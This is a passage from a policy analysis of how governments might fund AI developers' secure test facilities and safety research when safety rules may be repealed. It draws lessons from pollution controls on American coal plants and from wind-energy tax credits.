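*Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) examines the opposite strategy, in which a government fixes its support before it knows what the support will cost. In the paper's opening example, a firm can invest at a cost of 6 and earns 1 in each of two periods. The government will pay a subsidy at the end and may vary the amount with the state of its budget. Each unit of subsidy costs the government 1 if the budget is healthy and 2 if it is tight, and the two are equally likely. The firm can invest before or after it learns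 the state of the budget.

If the government can reserve the subsidy for firms that invest early, the cheapest plan is to pay 8 when the budget is healthy and nothing when it is tight. The expected payment is 4, which is just enough for the firm to break even. If the government cannot tell early investors from late ones, the plan fails because the firm can expect to gain 1.5 by waiting and investing only if the budget is healthy.

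To remove the firm's reason for waiting, the government has to pay something even when its budget is tight. The best plan pays 5 when the budget is healthy and 3 when it is tight. The firm still expects 4 and breaks even, but the expected cost to the government is now 5.5. A fixed subsidy of 4 would also work, but it would cost 6. So the government should provide some certainty, but less than a complete guarantee. The only reason to provide it is that the government cannot pay for early investment directly.

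A grant offered only for building this year pays firms to invest early, and the government can use one where it can check dates. It can date a test facility from permits and invoices, but it would find it much harder to date the development of an interpretability tool or the training of a security team. Choi and colleagues make the same point about intangible investment, and they show that knowing whether a firm has invested does not help the government unless it also knows when. Developers of intangible safety tools may therefore need support that the government fixes in advance, while a dated grant is cheaper for buildings.

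The full model covers many periods. News stays good until a breakdown, after which the bad state is permanent. This pattern would suit a rule whose supporters may lose control of the legislature. The best time to announce a subsidy depends on how much a firm would gain, without the subsidy, by waiting one more period. If that gain grows over time, the government can choose a date and announce then how the subsidy will depend on the final state. If the gain shrinks, as it might when a legal deadline approaches, the best policy is more complicated, and firms invest later than they would if the government could reward early investment directly.

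Certainty can also leave firms with more than they need to break even when investing earlier makes the government's policy more valuable to them. For example, if a subsidy were paid for each year a test facility operated, a developer that built early would collect more.

The analysis assumes that the government keeps its commitments. Choi and colleagues study a government that is unsure of its future costs but commits at the start to what it will do in each case. A developer that fears rollback doubts that the government will keep such commitments, so advice to fix support in advance is only as reliable as the contract or statute that guarantees the support.

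Support also affects how much a firm builds. *Optimal Subsidy Design for Productive Investment across Markets* (Pavlis, 2026) cites a renewable-energy model by Bigerna and colleagues in which higher support can lead investors to build earlier but on a smaller scale. A subsidy can draw them in before there is enough demand to fill a large plant. Similarly, an AI developer might respond to a generous grant by quickly building a small test hall, which could prove too small for the next generation of models. Paying by capacity or setting a minimum size would reduce this risk.

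Pavlis works out how to set the subsidy when firms can keep adding capacity and several markets share one budget. He assumes that each market has a single producer and that the regulator commits to a payment per unit of capacity. If only customers and producers benefit, the payment should never rise as demand rises. If the capacity is also valuable in itself, for example because it leaves society better prepared, the payment may first rise with demand and then fall. Much of the public value of a secure test facility is of this second kind, because society wants the facility ready before anyone has a dangerous model to test.

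### Incentives where mandates lack support

In the calculations so far, a subsidy supplements a rule. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes incentives for when rules are politically infeasible. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that the American government sees AI as a race with China and treats restrictions on developers as a handicap. A tax credit imposes no compliance costs, and a legislator can vote for it without voting to slow developers down.

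Arbel argues that the tax credit would influence even developers that can raise billions, because it would change how they divide their budgets, which he considers more important than the size of those budgets. He compares it to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded research on rare diseases. Pharmaceutical companies already had the money for such research but were spending it elsewhere, and regulators approved hundreds of orphan drugs in the decades after the Act. As evidence that AI has a similar problem, he cites OpenAI's promise to give a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured. He says the team ended up with 1 to 2 per cent.

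He also argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good mandates. Scores on many safety tests rise because models become more capable, so a developer can appear to make progress on safety without working on it. Subsidised research could produce better tests, and courts and regulators could later treat the best practices as the standard of reasonable care. If he is right, credits would also supply what a later law would need, which is a good answer to the complaint that they are a poor substitute for law.

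Besides credits for developers, the plan would give customers a tax reduction, perhaps 10 per cent of what they spend, for using systems with a safety certificate. This would extend the incentive to foreign developers that sell in the United States. Firms with a strong safety record would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and government data for safety research. A presidential medal and a public leaderboard would appeal to researchers' professional pride.

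The evidence for prestige is weaker than it looks. Arbel cites a federal programme whose participating workplaces have injury rates about half the industry average, but workplaces that are already safe are more likely to join. He also cites an estimated benefit-to-cost ratio of roughly 820 to 1 for a national quality award, but a ratio that high probably reflects the small cost of running an award as much as its effects.

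Governments can withdraw all of these incentives, as happened with American clean-energy tax credits. A procurement preference is like the running subsidy in the worked example, because a later administration can drop it and the developer would lose future sales just when it had a surplus facility. A multi-year purchase contract signed before construction begins would protect the developer better than a general policy of preferring safe suppliers.

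*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the most developed American proposal for a credit. It proposes a 25 per cent credit for research on AI security and responsible development that would expire after ten years. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings, redacted where security requires, and maintain a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the tax agency would administer the credit.

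If a $100 million test facility qualified, the credit would be worth $25 million. A developer would have ten years to claim it and could therefore wait for the vote without losing it. This makes the credit similar to a grant that stays open, which would need to be $30 million to get the developer to build before the vote. A $25 million credit would be enough only for developers that put the chance of repeal below about 24 per cent. A credit that was larger in the first year and then fell would speed up construction more for the same money.

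The credit may be much smaller. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and exempts $10 million of its income from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, this saves $2.1 million, about 5 per cent of the spending. A true 25 per cent credit would take the full $10 million off the tax bill. A company that makes a loss gains nothing from either version, so Haykel suggests Congress could make the credit refundable or let companies sell it.

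### Paying for what developers would build anyway

A subsidy is wasted if the developer would have built the same thing without it. Suppose four developers are planning identical facilities. Three put the chance of repeal at 5 per cent and are about to build, and the fourth puts it at 30 per cent. Giving each of them the one-year grant of $10.9 million costs $43.6 million and changes only the fourth developer's decision.

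Even that one decision is only partly due to the grant. Without it, the fourth developer would still build next year if the rule survived, which it thinks 70 per cent likely. In that case, the grant only brings construction forward. If the rule does not survive, the grant results in a test facility that would not otherwise exist, but that no law requires anyone to use. Whether the grant is good value depends on how much the public gains from such a facility.

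Americans for Responsible Innovation responds with a condition that spending must exceed the previous year's. This works reasonably well for a research team that grows steadily, but badly for a large building. A developer that spends $100 million on a facility in one year will find it hard to spend more on safety the next, so it may lose the credit for its ordinary research. It could avoid this by spreading construction over several years, but a government in a hurry wants the facility sooner. Using an average over several years as the baseline, or treating capital projects separately, would help.

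Governments can also restrict the subsidy to items that bring developers little private benefit. Few developers would pay for radio-frequency shielding for ordinary business reasons, but nearly all want logging software. A grant for shielding is therefore more likely than a grant for logging software to change what a developer does.

### Relabelling capability work as safety

Developers can also claim support for work that mainly makes their models more capable. The proposed American credit would cover eight areas, including robustness and human–AI collaboration. Making a model more robust also makes it a better product, and much of a product team's work could count as research on human–AI collaboration.

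Arbel thinks the risk of developers diverting safety subsidies is serious but manageable. He argues that developers already have strong incentives to spend on capabilities, so it would make little sense for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially at the risk of their reputations. But he underestimates how simple a scheme could be, because a developer can continue its existing work and describe more of it as safety research on its tax return. The tax saving is worth having even if it doesn't affect the firm's strategy.

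Arbel's other answers are more convincing. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) suggests detailed documentation of safety work and points out that the tax agency already has experience judging claims for research credits. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel) also proposes that the government recover tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Recovery gives a developer something to lose from a false claim. But it also brings back some of the uncertainty that an up-front grant removes, so the grounds for it should be narrow and exclude a change in the safety rule.

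Developers can relabel ordinary research as safety work more easily than they can relabel construction. An inspector can see whether a building has shielded walls and double-door entrances, and neither improves a model. But the developer can connect the isolated cluster of chips inside to its main network and use it for training. A grant that covers the walls and entrances but not the chips pays for the part that is hardest to resell and easiest to verify.

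### Subsidies in a race

Support for one developer affects its rivals too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Each developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. If a disaster occurs, nobody collects the prize and everyone suffers. The model uses two equations for each developer:

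p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and X_p and X_s are the computing power used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

If a developer doubles its spending on both, s, the odds of avoiding a disaster, changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by 29 per cent when θ is 2 and rise by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5. When all developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the world less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to know which case applies.

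Unless θ is low, a small discount on computing power for only one developer reduces safety. But a large enough discount can make disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it even after its rivals had fallen behind.

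Jensen and colleagues find that government subsidies for the more careful developer reliably reduce the risk of disaster only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and if only the winner's system can cause the disaster. When the difference is modest, the subsidy can increase the risk because the less careful rival cuts corners to keep up. If developers differ instead in how much a disaster would harm them, subsidising the less worried one is often better. Its lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners, and the more careful developer is less inclined to sacrifice safety to catch up.

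These results come from numerical tests at selected values. Jensen and colleagues call them robust observations and do not claim to have proved them. The subsidy in their model is a discount on all computing power, so it can go directly into performance, while a grant for shielding or guards cannot. They leave to future work the case in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper computing.

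Earmarking only partly answers the objection. If the developer would have bought the shielding anyway, the grant frees the same amount of its own money for chips and acts as a general subsidy. The subsidy is therefore most dangerous in a race when it adds the least safety. Earlier modelling by Han and colleagues, summarised by Jensen and colleagues, gives some support to subsidies over penalties. Both taxes on unsafe development and rewards for safe development reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could go too far and suppress useful innovation.

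### Sharing a facility

Developers could also each put less money at risk by sharing a facility. If three developers split the cost of the $100 million facility equally, each pays $33.3 million. If each still gets a private benefit of $4 million a year, worth $40 million, that benefit exceeds its share of the cost even without the rule. The developers would then build regardless of how likely they thought repeal was, and the government would not have to pay anything.

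That result assumes that one facility can serve three developers as well as one. Frontier developers tend to want tests just before a release, so they may want to use it in the same weeks. They would also have to bring their most valuable models into a building that their rivals help to run. Separate secure areas would ease that worry but would duplicate the shielding and entrances that made the facility expensive.

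A public facility removes the developer's cost entirely. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would create a test-bed at the US National Security Agency. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the agency their model weights at least 21 days before release and would face fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply. The bill reached the Senate on 21 July 2026, and FYI's legislative tracker, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors.

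Under such a law, taxpayers would bear the risk that the test-bed became redundant, and developers would bear the risk that a later Congress stopped funding it but kept the duty to test. Developers would then have no test facility of their own and would need years to build one. Even with a public test-bed, developers would still need secure facilities, because both they and the agency would have to protect the transfer of model weights.

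### Who receives the money

Most existing programmes pay outside researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, opened a grant scheme in October 2024 for research on the risks AI poses across society, with £4 million in its first phase and up to £200,000 per project. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The fund started with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing credits from Amazon. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had selected 60 projects in eight countries.

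Philanthropic money goes to similar recipients. Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research in early 2025. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with philanthropic partners in 2023, began with more than $10 million for independent researchers. Frontier developers are donors to that fund, as they are to the Alignment Project. Public computing schemes such as the American National AI Research Resource pilot also serve researchers and teachers who cannot afford their own computing resources.

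| Programme | Money | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| UK grants on risks across society | £4m in the first phase | Research projects |
| Alignment Project | £27m by February 2026, plus computing credits | Research projects |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40m | Research projects |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m at launch | Independent researchers |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Computing time and data | Researchers and teachers |
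| Proposed 25 per cent US credit | No fixed total; not law | AI developers |

The proposed credit is the only entry that would pay developers for their own safety work, though it is aimed at research. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported in March that the credit's supporters wanted Congress to include it in that year's budget package. The law Congress passed in July did not include it, and no later bill appears to either.

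Bills before Congress in 2026 offered little more to a developer planning a facility. In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills from a package covering federal research funding, cybersecurity and education. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. An omnibus bill described by PYMNTS would widen access to shared research resources, but its tax deductions are for employers that train their staff.

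Outside research can still give a developer tests and methods that it would otherwise have to pay for. But it cannot replace a secure building, and its funding is small compared with the cost of one. The Alignment Project's £27 million (roughly $36 million) would not pay for a five-megawatt test cluster for one year at the rates Epoch AI estimates for ordinary data centres.

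## Pollution controls on American coal plants

American coal plants provide some of the best evidence on how companies invest when a rule may not last. Their owners had to decide whether to install expensive pollution controls while courts were considering whether the rules were lawful. One such control, the scrubber, removes sulphur dioxide from a plant's exhaust gases. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) puts its cost at $319 per kilowatt of capacity, or about $160 million for a 500-megawatt unit. Engineers fit each scrubber to a particular plant, so the owner can recover little of that money by reselling it. The owner also benefits little from the cleaner air, which mostly helps people downwind.

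### The Clean Air Interstate Rule

Since 1995 the United States has limited sulphur dioxide from power plants through the Acid Rain Program. A plant needs a permit for every ton it emits, and owners can trade permits or save them for later. In May 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule (CAIR), which covered 28 eastern states. From January 2010, plants there would have to surrender two permits per ton instead of one. Permits issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton, so an owner that cut its emissions early could save permits for the stricter period. Permit prices rose as soon as the EPA announced the rule.

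Many owners therefore installed pollution controls early. According to *Open Source Energy System Modeling Using Break-Even Costs to Inform State-Level Policy* (2020), CAIR led them to fit scrubbers to 91 gigawatts of coal capacity between 2005 and 2011. They did this even though several states and power companies had challenged the rule in court.

In July 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the whole programme, but in December it let CAIR stay in effect while EPA wrote a replacement, as *Court Reinstates Clean Air Interstate Rule* (2008) reported. *Deeply divided court blocks vital clean air protections for millions* (2012), from the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, describes how the same court threw out the replacement in August 2012 and again kept CAIR in place.

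In one part of the lawsuit, Florida, Minnesota and Texas, which lie on the edge of the CAIR region, argued that EPA should have left them out because their emissions did not significantly affect other states. Every plant owner under CAIR faced some risk that the court would annul the whole rule, but owners in these three states also had a chance of being exempted if the rule survived.

Dorsey used this difference to measure the effect of legal uncertainty. He compared 81 coal-fired units in the three states with 880 units elsewhere under CAIR and 200 outside it, before and after the 2005 announcement. His method assumes only that the extra claim made owners in the three states less certain that they would have to comply, and that the broader challenges affected all owners under CAIR equally. He did not estimate how likely owners thought annulment was.

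Units in the three states reduced their emissions by less. After adjusting for differences between units, Dorsey found a gap of about 0.13 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel burned. That was almost as large as the early reduction he attributed to CAIR elsewhere, so units in the three states cut emissions little more than units the rule never covered. Among units without a scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have installed one by 2009. Their owners bought more permits and apparently more low-sulphur coal, and could stop buying both if the court released them from the rule. The evidence that they bought more low-sulphur coal is weaker, and the estimate is no longer statistically significant when Dorsey controls for fixed differences between plants.

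In December 2008 the court kept Florida and Texas in CAIR and released Minnesota. Scrubbers take one to two years to install. In 2010, units in Florida and Texas became more likely to install one than other units under CAIR. Minnesota had only nine units without scrubbers, and none of them installed one in 2010 or 2011.

The option to wait predicts this pattern, but the study cannot separate two reasons for delay. Some owners may have thought a scrubber would lose money at the odds they faced. Others may have expected a profit but preferred to see the ruling first. Both groups would have waited and then built once the court had decided.

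The three states also had less pollution left to cut. In 2004 their units emitted about half as much per unit of fuel as those in other CAIR states, and 40 per cent already had scrubbers, compared with 15 per cent in the other states. Dorsey therefore compared them with similar units in those states, which narrowed the gap to between 0.09 and 0.12 pounds. The gap was present even among plants run by the same companies in both groups of states, which makes it harder to attribute to managers' attitudes. Dorsey found no significant difference between the two groups when plants had to comply with an earlier phase of the Acid Rain Program.

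The cost of the delay is less certain. Dorsey estimated it at $386 million in his January 2017 draft and $252 million in his April draft. The April figure was $333 million in extra permit costs in Florida and Texas, minus $81 million saved in Minnesota, where owners had avoided buying scrubbers they turned out not to need. It did not subtract the interest that owners in Florida and Texas saved by building later. The published article, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), puts the cost at $124 million. It also reports that plants less likely to face regulation cut pollution by 13 per cent less on average.

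### The mercury standards before the deadline

EPA's attempts to control mercury from power plants had a similar history. Its first rule, completed in 2005, set up a trading scheme. A court struck it down in 2008, after some plants had already installed equipment and several states had begun to write their own mercury rules. In February 2012 EPA issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which also cover pollutants such as arsenic. Plants had to comply by April 2015, or by 2016 if they obtained an extension. Owners could not buy permits instead of cutting emissions, so most plants without the necessary controls had to install them or close.

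*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022) studies 310 generators in the eastern United States owned by merchant companies, which sell power at market prices. State mercury rules covered 93 of them, and the other 217 faced only the federal standards. The state rules met little serious legal opposition, partly because agencies had often developed them with the owners of large plants. How owners responded to those rules therefore indicates what they do when they are fairly sure a rule will last.

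| Years before the deadline | Installed controls, state rules | Closed, state rules | Installed controls, federal rule | Closed, federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 30 | 5 | 14 | 69 |

Cheaper natural gas and stricter standards could also explain the large number of closures under the federal rule. Gas prices had fallen a lot by then, which made coal plants less profitable, and the federal standards were stricter than some state rules. The timing of installations is better evidence of uncertainty, because nine of the 14 installations under the federal rule came in the last year, while 26 of the 30 under the state rules came earlier.

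Gowrisankaran and colleagues modelled each owner as deciding every year whether to install controls, close the generator or carry on. They then estimated which beliefs about enforcement best explained the owners' choices. The estimated probability that owners assigned to the government enforcing the standards fell from 100 per cent in 2012 to 43 per cent in 2014, then returned to almost 100 per cent in 2015. These estimates depend on how well the model captures the costs of installing controls and of closing, and they rest on only 14 installations, although the closures provide further evidence.

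Knowing earlier whether the rule would survive would not necessarily have reduced pollution. Gowrisankaran and colleagues give the example of a generator whose owner expects $50 million in future profits and has an even chance of having to buy $200 million of equipment. If the owner must decide before the court rules, staying open has an expected value of 50 − 0.5 × 200, or −$50 million, so the owner closes the generator. If the ruling comes first, the owner closes it only if the rule survives. With expected profits of $150 million, staying open has an expected value of $50 million, so the owner keeps the generator open while the ruling is pending, but would close it if the rule were known to have survived.

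Many merchant coal plants were already close to closing. In the model, settling the question in 2012 instead of 2016 would have raised the industry's profits by $1.39 billion but added between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion in pollution costs, partly because fewer plants would have closed. Gowrisankaran and colleagues note that settling it early would have reduced pollution if the plants had been unlikely to close. A profitable frontier developer is unlikely to leave the market over a testing rule, so that case is probably the better guide to AI, and early certainty would help safety more.

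### *Michigan v. EPA* and the later reversals

On 29 June 2015, more than two months after the main deadline, the Supreme Court ruled five to four against EPA in *Michigan v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate toxic emissions from power plants only if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The Court held that EPA should have considered the cost to utilities before making that finding, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Rejects EPA Mercury Rule for Power Plants* (2015). Legal Planet's *Mercury Rising* (2015) highlights the majority's reasoning that it would be irrational to spend billions of dollars for a few dollars of health or environmental benefits.

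The Court sent the case back to a lower court without suspending the standards. The ruling came too late to save most owners much money. The consultancy M.J. Bradley & Associates estimated that about 70 per cent of the coal fleet had installed controls by the April deadline, according to *Supreme Court Holds EPA Must Undertake Additional Analyses*. The law firm Faegre Baker Daniels reported that up to a third of coal plants had applied for a one-year extension. The owners of these plants had the most to gain if the lower court struck down the rule, but they could not safely stop work while it remained in force.

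It is less clear how much plants had spent by the day of the ruling. The closest figure comes from the American Public Power Association (APPA), which represents publicly owned utilities. In describing comments it sent to EPA in 2022, APPA says the power sector had spent $18 billion on compliance since the standards took effect. Much of the capital spending probably came before the 2016 deadline, but the total may include later running costs.

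EPA predicted that compliance would cost $9.6 billion a year, according to a summary on JD Supra. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023) concludes that the true cost was probably far lower, mainly because plants installed fewer controls than expected and paid less for them. An AI developer that relies on an early cost estimate could likewise overstate how much it would lose by building a facility if the rule were later rolled back.

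The legal basis for the standards changed several more times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | EPA considers costs and again finds regulation appropriate and necessary |
| May 2020 | EPA reverses that finding under the first Trump administration |
| March 2023 | EPA restores the finding under the Biden administration |
| 2024 | EPA tightens the standards |
| April and July 2025 | The second Trump administration exempts 71 coal plants from the tighter standards for two years |
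| February 2026 | EPA repeals the 2024 changes |

The 2012 limits stayed in force throughout. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that sued over the exemptions, reports them in its statement *EPA Dismantles Protections for Mercury and Air Toxics From Power Plants*. The group says most plants had met the 2024 limits or were on track to, often by adjusting existing equipment.

National Law Review's *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026) describes the repeal, which took effect on 27 April 2026. EPA uses filterable particulate matter (particles that a filter can catch) as an indicator of toxic metals other than mercury, and the repeal raised the limit on it from 0.010 back to 0.030 pounds per million British thermal units. Plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, returned to a looser mercury limit. Plant owners could also test for particles quarterly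 instead of monitoring them continuously.

AP's *Trump administration eases limits on coal plants for emitting mercury, other toxins* (2026) quotes EPA's deputy administrator praising the "highly effective original MATS standards", which were issued in 2012. The first Trump administration had withdrawn the legal finding behind those standards. By 2026 the industry had long since paid for the pollution-control equipment, so repealing the 2012 limits would have saved it mainly running costs.

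### Why utilities defended the standards

In its 2022 comments, APPA supported restoring the finding EPA had withdrawn, citing the need for regulatory and business certainty. Utilities that had complied also had financial reasons to want the standards kept.

The simplest concern was recovering the cost from customers. In many states, a public commission sets a utility's prices so that the utility can recover reasonable costs and earn a return on its capital. A utility pays for a scrubber or filter at the start but recovers the money over many years. If the rule disappears before then, customer groups can argue that they should no longer pay for equipment the law does not require. While the rule is in force, the utility can simply reply that the law requires it. This concern applies mainly to investor-owned utilities, because publicly owned ones usually set their own prices, though they also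 have to justify their bills to local customers.

Another reason was competition from plants that had not paid for controls. If the rule falls, these plants can sell power more cheaply because they have no controls to buy or run. This threat was greatest in June 2015, when about 30 per cent of the fleet had yet to install controls. It had largely gone by the time the Supreme Court refused to hear a later challenge to the standards. Nearly every plant complied by then, according to EDF's *Supreme Court Rejects the Latest Attack*. After that, the main competitive risk was that rivals would switch off their controls to save money.

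### Who pays when the rule falls

Dorsey's results suggest that price regulation made owners less worried about annulment. Texas had both price-regulated and merchant plants. At merchant plants, the additional legal uncertainty raised emissions by about 0.24 pounds per million British thermal units compared with other CAIR plants. At price-regulated plants, the effect was about a third as large. Merchant owners had to bear the loss if they bought an unneeded scrubber, while regulated utilities could expect to charge customers for it.

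*The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument* (Krumholz, 2019) gives suggestive evidence that customers pay for pollution controls. In regulated markets, average retail prices and utility revenues rose after owners settled pollution lawsuits.

This protection works like the compensation for repeal described earlier, except that customers pay instead of taxpayers. If customers had to cover $40 million of the developer's $60 million loss in the worked example, the developer would build now if the chance of repeal were 30 per cent or less, compared with 10 per cent or less without this protection.

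AI developers have no such customers. A developer can try to charge more for access to its models, but after a repeal it would compete with rivals that had never built a facility. This makes it much like a merchant power company, so the larger effect at merchant plants is more relevant to AI.

Giving AI developers the protection that utilities have would also bring problems. Aspuru studied coal plants between 2008 and 2019 and found that regulators approved upgrades mainly to support local mines. States that regulate utilities have also retired coal more slowly than others (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant, 2024). A regulator that guarantees cost recovery can sustain investment in an asset after the case for it has weakened, and an AI regulator could do the same with outdated test facilities.

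### What applies to AI safety tools

The coal evidence supports the prediction that companies delay investments they cannot recover when a court may soon release them from a rule. It also suggests that they look for ways to comply without committing much money. A power company could buy permits for a few years, and an AI developer might rent a test site or hire temporary evaluators if the law allows it. CAIR let plant owners postpone installing scrubbers and keep operating, but a developer that must test its models in a secure facility before release may have no cheaper way to comply.

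Scrubbers can last for decades, while much AI equipment becomes obsolete within a few years. This is a major difference because a scrubber's owner has to consider many future elections and court cases. CAIR stayed in effect for more than three and a half years after the court called it temporary, which would cover the economic life of a server if Brightman's estimate of three years is right. Keeping a rule in place temporarily could therefore justify buying servers for a test cluster, though it would not justify the shielded building around them.

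A similar study of AI companies would also be harder because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Dorsey could compare more than a thousand generating units, each too small to have much effect on permit prices. If two frontier developers delayed a test facility, researchers would struggle to tell whether legal uncertainty was the reason. Each company's decision could also affect its rivals and perhaps the rule itself, since a legislature may hesitate to enforce a deadline that half the industry is about to miss.

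Compliance is also much easier to observe at a power plant than in AI safety work. Monitors in the chimneys record sulphur dioxide emissions every hour, and EPA publishes the data, so a regulator can detect a missing or idle scrubber. Toxic metals are harder to track. Gowrisankaran and colleagues used sulphur dioxide emissions as a proxy for compliance with the mercury standards because different combinations of equipment can meet those standards, and equipment records alone could not identify which plants complied. AI safety work has no equivalent measurement. An inspector can confirm that a test facility exists but will find it harder to judge whether its tests are any good. A developer that doubts a rule will last could therefore keep the facility open and quietly cut back on testing.

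## American clean-energy tax credits

Coal plant owners feared that a court would remove a rule, while wind and solar developers have worried about losing their tax credits. The federal government helped pay for their projects through these credits, but Congress repeatedly let them expire and cut them short in 2025. The developers' spending shows how companies respond to the risk of losing a subsidy.

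### The wind credit and its lapses

Congress created the production tax credit in 1992. The credit reduced a wind farm owner's income tax by 1.5 cents for every kilowatt-hour the farm generated in its first ten years, and the rate rose with inflation. To qualify, a farm had to enter service before the credit expired. From 1999, Congress renewed the credit for only a year or two at a time. It let the credit lapse three times and renewed it retroactively each time.

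The installation figures up to 2005 come from the *Annual Wind Industry Report* (2009) by AWEA, the wind industry association. The renewal dates come from *Using the Federal Production Tax Credit to Build a Durable Market* (Wiser, Bolinger and Barbose, 2007). The last two rows of the table come from *Wind power capacity additions expected to increase in last quarter of 2014* (2014) by EIA, the government's energy statistics agency.

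| Year | New wind capacity (MW) | The credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 659 | Expired in June, renewed on 19 December |
| 2000 | 67 | In force |
| 2001 | 1,694 | Expired at the end of the year |
| 2002 | 412 | Renewed on 9 March |
| 2003 | 1,672 | Expired at the end of the year |
| 2004 | 372 | Renewed on 4 October |
| 2005 | 2,420 | In force, renewed early |
| 2012 | About 13,000 | Due to expire at the end of the year |
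| 2013 | Under 1,000 | Renewed on 1 January with an easier test |

US wind installations fell by 90 per cent in 2000, 76 per cent in 2002 and 78 per cent in 2004, each time after the wind energy tax credit had expired. When Congress began renewing the credit before it expired, installations rose every year, to 8,545 megawatts in 2008. But they also fell in 2010, when the credit was in force. EIA's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012) attributes that fall to the recession, cheaper natural gas and a shortage of investors who owed enough tax to use the credit.

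The credit was available throughout 2000 and 2013, but these were two of the worst years for wind installations because developers had hurried to finish projects before the previous deadline and needed time to prepare new ones. According to EIA's *Wind industry installs almost 5,300 MW of capacity in December* (2013), about 40 per cent of the capacity added in 2012 entered service in December. The research organisation RMI reports that developers installed 1.6 megawatts in the first three months of 2013 and no large turbines in the next three.

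### Why construction stopped

Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, argues that the obvious explanation, that wind farms lost money without the credit, was an unsupported assumption. She instead points to the long-term contracts under which developers sell power to utilities. Lenders generally refused to finance a wind farm without one, and at the end of 2006 such contracts covered 76 per cent of American wind capacity.

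Barradale's *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* makes an earlier version of the argument with a simple example. Wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce, and the credit is worth 2 cents. The developer can sell power for 3 cents if the credit is certain, but needs 5 cents if the credit is permanently gone. A utility that values the power at 5 cents or more will pay that price.

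If renewal is uncertain, the lender assumes there will be no credit, so the developer still needs 5 cents. But a utility that agrees to pay 5 cents will have overpaid if Congress renews the credit, because the developer will keep the extra 2 cents. The utility therefore waits, and nobody builds a wind farm that could have gone ahead with or without the credit. Uncertainty causes the same kind of delay in Bernanke's example of the energy cartel, except that here the buyer waits.

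Barradale claims that the two sides will fail to agree however much the utility values wind power. This is slightly too strong, because waiting delays the utility's benefit from the power. Suppose the utility discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and will learn in a year whether Congress has renewed the credit. If it values the power at 7 cents, it does better to wait when the chance of renewal is above 10 per cent. If it values the power at 15 cents, the chance must be above 50 per cent. Few utilities would value wind power that highly, so her conclusion holds in most realistic cases.

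Some direct evidence supports the bargaining argument. In early 2005 one utility asked developers for two bids, one assuming the credit would be renewed and one assuming it would not. A representative told Barradale that the bids differed by exactly the value of the credit. A contract with two prices would have ended the impasse, but utilities rarely signed one. Barradale says they had not worked out what they would do without the credit, and did not want Congress or their regulators to learn that they might pay more.

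Her broader claim, that the booms and busts had nothing to do with the underlying economics of wind, is less convincing. In 2006 she surveyed people who had attended wind-energy conferences, and about 300 answered most questions, a response rate of 8 to 9 per cent. Over 90 per cent thought some projects would go ahead if the credit disappeared permanently, but on average they expected only a third as many as with the credit.

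The survey respondents expected a permanent loss of the credit to cut wind installations to about a third of their average, and installations fell nearly that far in the slow years. Installations averaged 1,053 megawatts a year over 2001 and 2002, a third of which is 351, and developers installed 412 in 2002. A third of the average for 2003 and 2004 is 341, and developers installed 372 in 2004. Bargaining can explain why utilities waited for Congress, but the survey does not show that most wind farms would have gone ahead without the credit.

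### The rush before a deadline

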